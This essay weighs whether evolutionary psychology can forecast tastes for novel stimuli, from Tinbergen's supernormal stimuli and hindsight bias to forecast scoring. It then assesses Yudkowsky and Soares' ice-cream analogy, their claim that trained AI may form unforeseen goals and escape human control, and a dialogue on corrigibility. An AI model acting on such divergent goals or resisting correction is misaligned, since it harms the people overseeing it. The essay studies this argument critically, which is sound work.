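# Can evolutionary psychology predict human tastes in new environments, and what does its record imply for predicting AI preferences?

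## What is being asked, and how to tell a forecast from an explanation

Ice cream combines sugar, fat and cold in a way that no food did while human taste was evolving, and people who try it for the first time usually want more. Evolutionary psychology is the study of the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection shaped to solve problems our ancestors faced. It explains the appeal of ice cream by saying that ancestors who liked sweet and fatty food got more energy and left more children, and that we inherited their liking. This explanation may well be right, but anyone who gives it today already knows that people like ice cream. The question is whether someone who knew only how our ancestors lived could have predicted that people would like ice cream, or at least something close to it. The same question arises for pornography, video games and social media.

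The question also bears on artificial intelligence. Developers know a lot about the data, tasks and rewards an AI system learned from, but much less about what it will choose in situations its training did not include. Human evolution is the most familiar case of a process that rewarded certain results and produced creatures with tastes of their own. Writers on AI therefore cite it, often with ice cream as the example, to argue that knowing how a system was trained does not reveal what it will prefer. Evolutionary psychologists, long accused of telling just-so stories, hold that their reasoning makes real predictions. Judging between these claims requires some knowledge of how selection produces a preference, and a standard for what counts as having predicted one.

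### Proxies, mechanisms and mismatch

Under natural selection, a gene variant spreads if the animals that carry it leave more offspring, whatever those animals want. Confer, Easton and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, sort the products of this process into adaptations, which reliably solved some problem of survival or reproduction; by-products, which accompany adaptations but have no use of their own; and random noise. They class fear of dangerous snakes as an adaptation and fear of harmless snakes as a by-product. A liking for ice cream is presumably a by-product too.

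Selection often favours something an animal can't detect. An animal can't taste how much usable energy a fruit contains, but it can taste sweetness. In the ancestral environment (the conditions under which selection formed the preference), sweet things mostly contained usable energy, so animals that liked sweetness ate better. Sweetness was a proxy, a cue that stood in for what selection favoured. Animals inherit the liking for sweetness, but whether sweet things contain usable energy depends on the environment.

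That link can break. Inbreeding harms offspring, but people cannot inspect each other's genes, and Confer and colleagues describe evidence that the mind relies on a cue instead. The longer a boy and a girl live together in childhood, the less they attract each other later and the more the idea of sex with each other repels them. For most of human history, the children one grew up with were mostly siblings, but in Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, unrelated children grew up side by side, so the cue was present anyway. Biologists call this a mismatch, meaning that an evolved mechanism works badly because the environment has changed. A mismatch can also be a missing response. Snakes, spiders and heights appear on lists of common phobias far more often than cars and guns, although cars and guns now kill more people. So a forecaster who knows only that the environment has changed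 cannot yet tell whether people will respond to something new too strongly or hardly at all.

To settle that, it helps to know the mechanism, meaning the receptors, brain circuits and learning rules that produce the preference in a living individual. This differs from knowing the selection history, which is the record of which traits helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Confer and colleagues compare the difference to that between knowing how the liver's tissue works and knowing what the liver is for. They argue that a complete science needs both kinds of knowledge, and that knowing the function guides the search for the mechanism.

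Knowing what selection rewarded is not enough to forecast a taste, because many mechanisms would have earned the same reward. For example, one animal might like sweetness, another might like whatever left it feeling full an hour later, and a third might eat what its mother eats. In a forest with ripe fruit, all three eat the fruit, so selection does not favor any of them over the others. A drink with an artificial sweetener and no calories would be a novel stimulus, meaning one absent from the environment in which the preference evolved. The first animal would drink it, the second would lose interest after a few tries, and the third would wait to see what its mother does. Someone with a perfect record of the forest, but no knowledge of the animals' internal mechanisms, could not have predicted which of these would happen.

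### Tinbergen's eggs and beaks

The best-known demonstrations that animals respond to proxies come from the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who worked with crude models of birds, fish and eggs. He argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that innate behaviour responds to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest. In spring the male three-spined stickleback has a red belly and attacks other males that enter its territory. Tinbergen placed models in more than twenty of these territories. Crude shapes with a red underside drew fierce attacks, while lifelike models without red drew little or no response. The ornithologist David Lack found much the same in English robins, which attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown. Herring gulls sat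 equally readily on blue, yellow, black or white eggs, provided the shape was right, although they threw red objects out of the nest.

Experimenters can exaggerate a cue that an animal follows. Tinbergen's colleague Konrad Lorenz found that a gigantic egg triggered the movement a greylag goose uses to roll a stray egg back into its nest, according to *summary classic ethology*, a page from a psychology textbook. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett gives a popular account of Tinbergen's work, in which birds whose own eggs were small, pale blue and speckled with grey preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. An artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved is called a supernormal stimulus.

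The beak experiments are more instructive for forecasting because later researchers re-examined them. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which has a red spot near the tip, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck showed hatchlings a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted pecks. Ross-Smith (2009) recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* that models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than normal ones. The strongest stimulus was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed end, though it did not look like a gull's head.

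A biologist who knew that chicks must get food from a parent's bill could have predicted that they would peck at bill-like things, and perhaps at red ones, but nothing in the chicks' selection history points to the rod's three white rings. Tinbergen and Perdeck found the rod by trying out models, and only then proposed an evolutionary reason for the preference: a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks elongated. Ross-Smith tested this idea on lesser black-backed gulls and found little support for it. The idea does not account well for the white rings, and chicks of gull species whose adults have no red spot also respond supernormally. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the rod instead appeals to the chicks' inborn food preferences, since they chose food items that shared its stripes, redness or thinness. But the experiments could not rule out that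 the whole effect is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. Nearly sixty years after the discovery, the evolutionary explanation was still unsettled, even though the preference itself was easy to measure.

Such trouble is to be expected more generally. As Ross-Smith notes, drawing on the biologists Arak and Enquist, a preference for a stimulus that no animal has ever met stays hidden until the stimulus appears. Selection has therefore had no opportunity to strengthen or remove it. Evolutionary history can help forecast responses to new stimuli only so far as they resemble old ones, and which resemblances matter depends on the mechanism.

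Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard, applies the idea to people, listing sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, television and video games as human supernormal stimuli. The comparison is illuminating and could be correct in every case, but it is postdiction, an explanation fitted to a known outcome, because all of these products were already selling when Barrett listed them.

### What hindsight does to an explanation

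Explanations after the fact feel stronger than they are. Fischhoff (2003) measured by how much in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that started research on the subject. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on their own ground, while the British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. One group then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four had false information.

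Students who did not see the final sentence gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Reporting a Gurkha victory had a similar effect, raising the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect on the odds was greater for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

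Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how relevant they judged the evidence to be. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the officers' hard-won caution scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they largely failed.

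Replications of that second experiment have had mixed results. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, also lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and a mean effect of 0.60. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias extends well beyond it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes findings from settings including clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation and court judgments, and adds that warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference.

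For example, once we know that people love ice cream, the scarcity of sugar and fat in the ancestral environment looks like a decisive explanation. If people had tried ice cream and disliked it, a theorist could have pointed out that our ancestors never ate frozen food and that many adults digest milk badly.

### Does prediction count for more?

A late explanation can still be true, and philosophers of science disagree about how much its lateness counts against it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the standard definitions. A hypothesis that fits some data accommodates them if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts them otherwise. By this definition, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew of the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but the theory is usually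 credited with predicting the drift because Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory.

Hardly anyone now defends the view that only predictions support a hypothesis. Dellsén gives the example of a hypothesis that has predicted a hundred results, which a scientist then adjusts to fit one more. The scientist has designed the new version to fit all hundred and one, so on the strict view nothing supports it, and the older, worse version has more support. Other philosophers have held that predicting results is intrinsically better than fitting known ones, which gives a strange importance to how someone came up with an idea. A weaker and more common view is that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in the hypothesis. Patrick Maher thinks this virtue is a reliable method of making hypotheses, and Marc Lange thinks it is unity, as opposed to a string of unrelated claims.

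The version that matters most for evolutionary psychology is in Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A curve with enough bends can overfit by passing through every point on a graph, accidents included, and it will then predict the next point badly. When a hypothesis correctly predicts a new observation, that is some evidence that its author did not overfit. Building a hypothesis around a known observation, which is called accommodation, provides no such evidence. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

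Evolutionary accounts of tastes are very flexible. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A How-To Guide*, Lewis, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017) list ancestral problems that range from escaping predators and finding nutritious food to managing one's reputation and seeking retribution. The list is so long that a theorist can link almost any successful product to some ancestral problem. Lewis and colleagues accept research that works back from an observed behaviour to a hypothesis, so long as the hypothesis then yields testable claims. This is the kind of safeguard Hitchcock and Sober have in mind, but it covers only the further claims, and the behaviour that started the inquiry is still accommodated rather than predicted.

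Dellsén also finds an advantage in accommodation. Someone who builds a hypothesis around existing data had no motive to fake the data in its favour, so accommodated data are, other things equal, more trustworthy. This is a fair point about laboratory science but matters little here, because nobody suspects that the popularity of ice cream is fabricated. The greater worry is that a theorist will falsely claim to have predicted a result. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher Gardner's judgment that lying about this would be dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results". With tastes, a theorist could also make the false claim sincerely. A psychologist who grew up eating ice cream cannot easily show, even to themselves, that it played no part in their theory of why people like sugar and fat.

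### Four requirements

It is therefore safest to be stricter than the philosophers' definition and require a date. From here on, a forecast means a statement made before the outcome was known and specific enough to turn out wrong. It also needs a grain, or level of detail, which can range from a broad category of things people will like to a single item and its rank. It must state what information the forecaster had, because someone who has read last year's sales figures is not forecasting from evolutionary theory alone. Finally, it needs a baseline to beat, which is what a sensible forecaster would have predicted without evolutionary theory.

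A small case in Tinbergen's paper nearly meets all of these. When Tinbergen and Lorenz each got their first specimen of the Central American fish *Cichlasoma meeki*, each noticed the black patch with a golden rim on its gill cover and concluded, before seeing the fish fight, that it must threaten rivals head-on by spreading its gill covers. Each wrote to tell the other about his prediction and that it had proved correct, and the letters crossed in the post. The prediction was specific about both the body part and the direction of the display. It is also clear that they based it on the fish's markings and what they knew of its relatives.

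The baseline weakens the case. Tinbergen remarks in the same paper that a great many fish threaten by raising their gill covers, so a naturalist with no theory of signals might have made the same guess and been right fairly often. He also reports the success without saying how many such guesses had failed.

### Keeping score

We can put numbers on baseline and grain. Suppose 1,000 new foods are about to go on sale and one will become the favourite. A forecaster with no theory gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. To identify the winner with certainty, that forecaster needs log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

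A theorist reasons from the ancestral environment that the favourite will be fatty, sweet or salty. The theorist puts 80% on the hundred foods that fit this description, spread evenly, so each gets 0.80 ÷ 100 = 0.008. The other 900 share the remaining 20% and get about 0.00022 each. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the theorist's probability for the winner divided by the baseline's. If the winner is one of the hundred, that is log₂(0.008 ÷ 0.001) = log₂(8) = 3 bits. The theorist has then supplied 3 of the 10 bits needed to name the food, and the other 7 are needed to narrow "something sweet or fatty" down to "ice cream".

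If the winner lies outside the hundred, the theorist gave it less than a quarter of the probability that blind guessing would, and the score is log₂(0.00022 ÷ 0.001), a loss of about 2.2 bits. Over many such rounds, the theorist beats blind guessing only if the winner is among the hundred at least 42% of the time. Putting all the probability on the hundred would raise the gain only from 3 bits to 3.3, and a single winner from outside would then bring an infinite loss, because the theorist had given it zero probability.

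Blind guessing is a weak baseline, however. Anyone who has watched children at a birthday party knows, without any theory of evolution, that people like sweet things. Suppose such an observer assigns a 60% probability to each of the same hundred foods.

| Forecaster | Share placed on the 100 foods | Score if the winner is among them | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 10% | 0 | 0 |
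| Observer without evolutionary theory | 60% | +2.6 bits | −1.2 bits |
| Theorist | 80% | +3.0 bits | −2.2 bits |
| Theorist who is certain | 100% | +3.3 bits | unlimited loss |

The theorist's advantage over this observer is only 0.4 bits, down from 3, when the winner is sweet, fatty or salty, and the theorist does one bit worse when it is not. Most of evolutionary theory's apparent success was common knowledge about what people already ate. The theory can still improve on the observer's forecast by shifting probability among the hundred foods, for example towards those that combine sugar with fat, or by naming a taste that the observer would have missed.

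## The view that knowing the training does not reveal the taste

Someone who knows that selection favoured a taste for sugar, fat and salt can narrow down which new foods people will like most, but can't predict the favourite. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers of advanced AI are in the same position, and that this will prove fatal. They make the case in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

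### The aliens' guess

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely and try to predict what humans will want to eat. The aliens know that human taste buds evolved to favour digestible sources of chemical energy, mainly sugar and fat. They may also work out that we crave salt, because our bodies have to stay as salty as they were in the ancestral environment. From this they reasonably guess that humans will enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they fail to predict ice cream.

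The chapter then applies the lesson to AI, in a passage that *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical review, quotes at length. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little, based only on its outward behaviour and the consequences. Suppose they want a helpful assistant. Training may produce internal machinery that steers the model towards, say, cheerful replies from users and away from angry ones. Such a model doesn't care about cheerfulness as such. If it later becomes smart enough to invent its own options, it will find interactions it prefers to those with any cheerful user, much as people invented ice cream.

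Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection and gradient descent both reward outward results, and neither specifies the internal mechanism that produces them.
2. Many different mechanisms give the same results in the environment where the rewarding takes place, but different results elsewhere.
3. A creature that becomes able to make new things will make whatever its mechanism responds to most, which may be unlike anything in its past.
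4. So knowing what the process rewarded, and how the creature behaved at the time, doesn't tell an observer what the creature will prefer once it has new options.
5. Therefore developers can't tell from an AI's training what it will prefer once it is much more capable, and its preferences are very unlikely to match ours.

In a weak form, the first two premises are hard to dispute, since the animals that like sweetness, fullness or their mother's food would all have eaten the same fruit in the same forest. But the premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that an AI's preferences will be unpredictable, and an unpredictable preference could still be harmless. To conclude that the preferences are "very unlikely to match ours", Yudkowsky and Soares also need most of the preferences an AI might end up with to be bad for people, and developers to be unable to find and fix the oddities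 in time. On the second point, they argue that some oddities will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or has built further AIs. Whether any of this carries over from evolution to AI is a separate dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in one very coarse forecast about AI, though they think finer ones are hopeless. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard humanity's loss of control over superhuman AI as the "one easy call". The book's online supplement, *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, explains their reasoning. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being flattened by a truck, because a flattened robot can't fetch coffee. Many different goals give an AI similar reasons to do things that endanger people, so one can expect danger without knowing the goal.

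### How the example changed

Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example long before the book, without the aliens or bears. He said nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. That made ice cream an ordinary supernormal stimulus, like the giant blue eggs.

A commenter pointed out that this was false. Our ancestors had honey, which is 82% sugar, and animal fat, and they could have poured one over the other. The commenter's figures give the following comparison, if we count honey as free of salt:

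| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The last mixture beats ice cream on all three counts, and anyone near the sea or a salt deposit could have added more salt. The commenter also cited an experiment in which the ice cream people liked best had about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far less than honeyed fat has. So liking increases with sugar and fat only up to a point and then falls, and we can't work out where that point is just from knowing that our ancestors needed energy.

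Yudkowsky conceded the point but said the analogy still held and was, if anything, more meaningful, though harder to explain to a general audience. In his restated version, humans ended up preferring a food that didn't exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the micronutrients that came with ancestral food. It resembles things that used to be scarce, such as sugar and fat, but its appeal also depends on features that match nothing obvious in our past, such as being cold and not melted. He thought this would have been almost impossible to predict by any simple method.

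The commenter replied that melted ice cream and lukewarm cola both taste far too sweet, and guessed that people evolved to reject food that is too sweet. Chilling would then get around the rejection by dulling the sweetness, while the sugar still reaches the bloodstream and is rewarding there. Another reader thought that cold might merely draw attention away from the sweetness, and asked what harm a dislike of very sweet food would have prevented, but nobody settled the matter.

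The change matters because the two versions support different conclusions. If ice cream were just a bigger dose of sugar, fat and salt than nature offered, it would have been fairly easy to predict by identifying those cues and assuming people would like stronger versions of them. The original example was therefore a poor illustration of unpredictability. The new one is better because strengthening the cues gives honeyed fat, but people buy ice cream. However, it depends on a factual claim that the old version didn't need, that people like honeyed fat less than ice cream.

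The view also depends on a fictional forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares knew about ice cream when they wrote the aliens' guess, and they chose both what the aliens know and how they reason from it. A careful alien, like the theorist with the thousand new foods, would have spread its probability over many sweet, fatty and salty foods, including ice cream, and scored well when ice cream proved popular. An alien that put all its probability on bear fat would know just as much about human evolution but handle uncertainty worse.

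### The tasting at Inkhaven

In November 2025 a blogger finally tried the dish, as described in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* on the blog Signore Galilei. The blogger bought a jar of bear fat online and served it with local honey, flaky salt, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. The fat was rendered rather than raw because of the risk of parasites. Straight from the fridge it held its shape like a scoop of ice cream, and it tasted like steak fat, but stronger and smoother. The blogger rated the combination 6 or 7 out of 10 and thought it would make a better appetiser than dessert.

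About ten people came and six filled in a survey, rating both the bear fat and ice cream out of 10. Nobody gave the bear fat less than 7:

| Taster | Bear fat with honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

Two of the six preferred the bear fat, three preferred ice cream and one rated them equally. Both foods averaged exactly 8.5.

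This is good evidence that some people enjoy the dish a great deal, which many readers of the book would have doubted. It is almost no evidence of how many people would prefer it to ice cream. Even if the six had been a random sample of humanity, two out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 78%. They were far from random, since they had chosen to try bear fat and then stayed to fill in a form. The blogger adds that the snack was a novelty, that it came with fancy ingredients, and that the tasters compared it with ice cream from memory. They also ate only a little, and several people who discussed the result expected that half a cup would make them feel sick.

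Yudkowsky suspected that some of his admirers were set on proving him wrong, or hadn't much liked ice cream in the first place. The ratings fit the second suspicion quite well, since the two people who preferred bear fat also gave ice cream its two lowest scores. Defenders of the example asked why nobody was betting on the dish's commercial success if a third of tasters liked it better than ice cream. One sceptic proposed a better test, which was to give away ice cream and bear fat at two stalls in a public place, and offered to bet on which would draw the longer queue. Others noted that this would partly measure whether passers-by are willing to try bear at all. Requiring everyone to taste both before choosing a full helping would be more informative. The sceptic was extremely confident that ice cream would still win, and that seems likely.

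How well the aliens did depends on what they predicted. If they predicted that humans would enjoy honeyed bear fat, the tasting supports them. If they predicted that humans would like it at least as much as ice cream, the question is still open. If they predicted that it would fill every supermarket's freezers, they were wrong. The example seems so striking partly because readers hear the modest first prediction but judge it by what supermarkets sell.

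### Farming, liking and hindsight

Perhaps ice cream became more popular than bear fat for reasons that have little to do with taste. Bears are dangerous, hard to fence in and slow to breed, and they don't live in herds. They also eat some meat, which makes them expensive to feed, because each step up a food chain loses roughly nine tenths of the energy. A cow eats grass and can be milked for years. On this account, the aliens were right about human taste but overlooked the difficulty of farming bears, which they would have recognized with a little thought.

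The blogger accepts much of this but still sees merit in the argument. We could know that people would enjoy any sweet, salty and fatty food they came across without knowing what they will actually produce and eat. For an AI, what matters is what it would do in practice, and that depends on a complicated world as well as on its tastes. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion, but it changes the argument, because a complicated world would make the AI's behaviour hard to predict even if developers knew its preferences perfectly.

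A better defence replaces bear fat with lard or beef tallow. Either one, mixed with honey and salt, would be cheap to make in bulk, but hardly anyone sells such a mixture. The critics responded by pointing to texture and digestion. Tallow is waxy at room temperature, and a large helping of pure fat makes many people queasy. The fat in cream is dispersed in water as fine droplets and is easier to digest. That could be why people put butter on bread and fry potatoes in tallow, but eat frozen cream by the bowl.

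These explanations are plausible, and some would be easy to test, but they all came from people who already knew that humans prefer ice cream. One reader asked the person who proposed the digestion theory to predict some other feature of the evolved world equally well, without knowing the outcome. That person replied that this was the wrong test, because the theory came from eating a lot of pure fat and noticing what happened, not from reasoning forward from the ancestral environment. The reply added that any aliens who had travelled so far to get the answer right would surely abduct a few humans and run the same experiment.

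That reply supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than it undermines them. It includes the concession that the selection history alone doesn't lead to ice cream, and its only claim is that modest knowledge of human digestion gets much closer. The AI researcher Quintin Pope similarly looks at living people, and traces their taste for ice cream to the rewards they get from eating it.

The thought experiment also doesn't specify exactly what the aliens know. To predict chocolate ice cream, they would need to know that mammals feed their young on milk, that some of those mammals can be herded, and that certain plants make stimulants that also act on human nerves. Ice cream would be a decent guess if they knew all this, but if they knew only the energy content of food, they might propose petrol. How predictable ice cream seems therefore depends on what knowledge the storyteller chooses to give them.

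Some popular foods also resemble the aliens' guess, including maple-glazed bacon, Peking duck and akutaq, a whipped Arctic treat also known as Eskimo ice cream. Ice cream is similarly close to milkshakes, gelato and frozen yoghurt. Historical accidents that no theory of taste could predict may have determined which of these foods sold best. If so, human taste never contained some of the missing information, and failing to predict it doesn't count against evolutionary reasoning in particular.

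One defender of the argument saw a problem with using the supply chain to explain why people eat ice cream instead of honeyed bear fat. If people really do prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, they should switch to bear fat as humanity grows richer and more capable, and the aliens' forecast should become more accurate. The argument about AI needs the reverse, because it holds that an AI looks predictable while it has few options and surprises us once it can get what it really wants. The defender answered that neither food is the best possible one, and that people who could engineer any food, or alter their own taste buds, would choose something much stranger than either. That may be right, but nobody has observed it, so it can't count as a success or a failure for either side.

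*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a different objection, that human tastes turned out only slightly odd. Someone who knew that our ancestors did well by eating berries might be surprised by ice cream, but ice cream isn't wildly different from berries. A truly alien outcome would be people devoting their lives to eating as much sugar as the body can survive. A reader replied that we call ice cream normal because humans like it, so the example isn't evidence that an AI's preferences will seem normal to us. The reviewer accepted this but kept the narrower point that the evolutionary example supports expecting weird preferences, but not extremely bizarre ones.

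The narrower point seems right about food, since people got the sugar and fat that a forecaster would have expected, though in an unexpected form. Yudkowsky and Soares find little comfort in this because they think an AI's preferences could resemble what its developers intended about as closely as ice cream resembles berries and still lead to a future without people. So they and the reviewer disagree mostly about how much harm a near miss would do.

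### The general form of the argument

Yudkowsky's *On Fleshling Safety* (2025) makes the argument without using food as an example. It is a dialogue between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius. Long ago, Trapaucius seeded a planet with a simple self-copying molecule, and humans have since evolved there. He plans to tell them that he is their creator and that they must hand over their precious metals. He expects them to obey because robots have "korrigibility", a built-in readiness to accept correction from whoever made them. He has also seen human children listen to their parents, and he attributes the children's disobedience to error.

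Klurl replies that many other mechanisms would make children sometimes listen to their parents. Children might have some mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect", which would serve them well at home but give them no reason to obey a robot in a spaceship. Korrigibility seems the simplest explanation to Trapaucius only because his language has a short word for it. Written out as a program, it takes many kilobytes, and there was no reason for evolution to produce that program in particular.

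Trapaucius protests that evolution isn't random and surely favours obedience. Klurl agrees, but says the question is how strongly. Suppose selection favours korrigibility over each rival mechanism by a factor of *r*, and there are *n* rivals. The chance of getting korrigibility is *r* ÷ (*r* + *n*). If selection favours it ten to one but there are 1,000 rivals, the chance is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If selection favours it a trillion to one and there are ten rivals, it is nearly certain. This is the clearest statement of the view, because it allows that some forecasts succeed. The robots build space stations, and their clients can't predict where any tile will go. But the clients can safely predict that visitors will be pleased, because the builders select very strongly for that.

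Klurl also gives an example from the study of evolution. Foxes that eat too many rabbits will starve, and in the dialogue the first theorists to consider this problem expected evolution to produce foxes that hold back. More careful mathematics showed that a fox that holds back leaves fewer offspring than its greedy neighbours, so restraint spreads only under extreme conditions. When experimenters created those conditions by breeding from whichever groups grew slowest, some of the animals began eating each other's young. Klurl concludes that one shouldn't start from the outcome one hopes for. But the example also supports evolutionary forecasting, because the more careful mathematics was right about the foxes.

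Some readers objected to how the story is built. Klurl keeps naming possibilities, such as love for parents or a rapid advance to nuclear weapons, that Trapaucius dismisses. They turn out to be true because the author lives on Earth and knows what happened here. One reader parodied this with a character who worries that a random device will display 8,888,888,888. A second character gives silly reasons why it won't, and then it does, even though refuting those reasons would not have been evidence for that number.

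Defenders answered that Klurl only refuses to rule these things out and isn't predicting them, and that real examples are the fairest to use because nobody can say they are impossible. That clears Klurl of overconfidence. But readers who see Klurl's suggestions repeatedly come true will tend to credit Klurl with foresight. The story gives no grounds for this, because Klurl's list of possibilities, like the aliens' bear fat, comes from someone who already knew the answer.

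Another objection accepts the story on its own terms. Klurl arrives at "love" by reasoning that parents and children share genes and therefore an interest. If evolutionary reasoning can get that close to real human feelings, the number of serious rivals can't be astronomically large. The obvious answer is that the number depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. There may be only a handful of broad ways for a child to be attached to its parents, but a vast number of ways for that attachment to affect how the child responds to a robot asking for iridium.

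One reader liked the idea of comparing the strength of the filter with the number of rivals, but asked for real-world figures. The dialogue contains none for humans or for AI. The same reader remarked that the hopeful side has offered little more than the judgment that the filter looks strong enough.

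## The view that evolutionary reasoning makes real predictions

The story about aliens who guessed bear fat was written by people who already knew the answer. Evolutionary psychologists have also made predictions about people that nobody had yet tested, and then tested them. Some were right, and at least one famous prediction was wrong. The field's defenders count both the successes and the failures in its favour.

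### The charge of storytelling

Defenders of this view are answering an accusation older than evolutionary psychology. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused evolutionary biologists of inventing a use for every feature of an animal and treating it as an explanation. They argued that biologists usually replaced a failed story with another of the same kind, and that many accepted a story merely because it was consistent with natural selection, although "plausible stories can always be told". Gould had already named these explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features.

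One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked both the dummy and his mate. The next two times, he attacked the dummy less and his mate hardly at all. Barash concluded that males guard against being cuckolded, a danger that passes once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might simply have recognised the same dummy. Barash could have checked by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

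Another team repeated the study on a related species and found that the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement females might be scarce, so males had to put up with the mates they had. It concluded that both studies fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

These critics wrote before modern evolutionary psychology took shape in the late 1980s, and most of the researchers they criticized studied other animals, but the new field faced the same accusation. The fullest recent answer is *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, published in *American Psychologist* in January 2026 by Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, including David Buss, one of the field's best-known researchers. It cites a survey of 111 academics, who on average neither clearly accepted nor clearly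 rejected the claim that the field's theories are unfalsifiable.

### Four levels of claim

Costello and colleagues think critics run together claims of four different kinds:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| General theory | Evolution by natural selection |
| Middle-level theory | Parental investment theory, on how the effort each sex puts into offspring shapes mating |
| Hypothesis | The sex that invests more will be choosier about mates |
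| Prediction | Women will want more time than men before deciding to have sex |

A false prediction counts against the hypothesis it came from, and a middle-level theory can fail too. Parental investment theory, for example, predicts that the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates and that the other sex will compete for it. Females invest more in most species, but males do in some pipefish and seahorses, so males of those species should be choosy and females should compete for them. The theory could easily have failed this test, but biologists found the predicted pattern in these species, and also in Mormon crickets and the red phalarope, a wading bird.

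No psychological experiment tests natural selection itself. Costello and colleagues defend this by citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists may reasonably keep a core theory and revise a "protective belt" of assumptions around it when predictions fail. The revisions have to lead to new discoveries, or the scientists are merely making excuses for the failed predictions.

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts the top row of the table. Forecasting a taste is difficult because the forecast is in the bottom row, and each step down requires assumptions that don't follow from natural selection.

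Costello and colleagues describe three hypotheses from the lower rows that failed. One was that men evolved to become readier to rape when they have no other chance of reproducing. But in a study of 156 young heterosexual men, those with more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force. Another, from the biologist E. O. Wilson, was that genes for male homosexuality survive because gay men help their relatives raise children. To make up for it genetically, a man who gave up having two children would need to enable at least four extra nieces or nephews. Gay men in several industrialised countries report investing no more in their relatives' children than other men do, although some studies in Samoa and Mexico found a difference. The third is the ovulatory shift hypothesis, whose long history is covered separately.

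### Predictions made before the data

Evolutionary psychologists have predicted things nobody had looked for, which is a better argument for the field than its predictions merely being falsifiable. In *Beyond just-so stories*, DeBruine (2009) concedes that critics are often right about after-the-fact explanations and offers examples of predictions made in advance.

People overestimate heights. Russell Jackson and Lawrence Cormack predicted that they would do so more when looking down from the top than when looking up from the bottom, because climbing down causes many more falls than climbing up. One older theory implied that people would overestimate more from the bottom, because going up takes more energy, and another implied no difference. Jackson and Cormack took people to a car park 14.4 metres tall and had them direct a researcher to stand as far away along the ground as the car park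 was tall. From the bottom, people placed the researcher 20.6 metres away on average, or 43% too far. From the top, they chose 26.5 metres, or 84% too far. Almost 90% overestimated more from the top.

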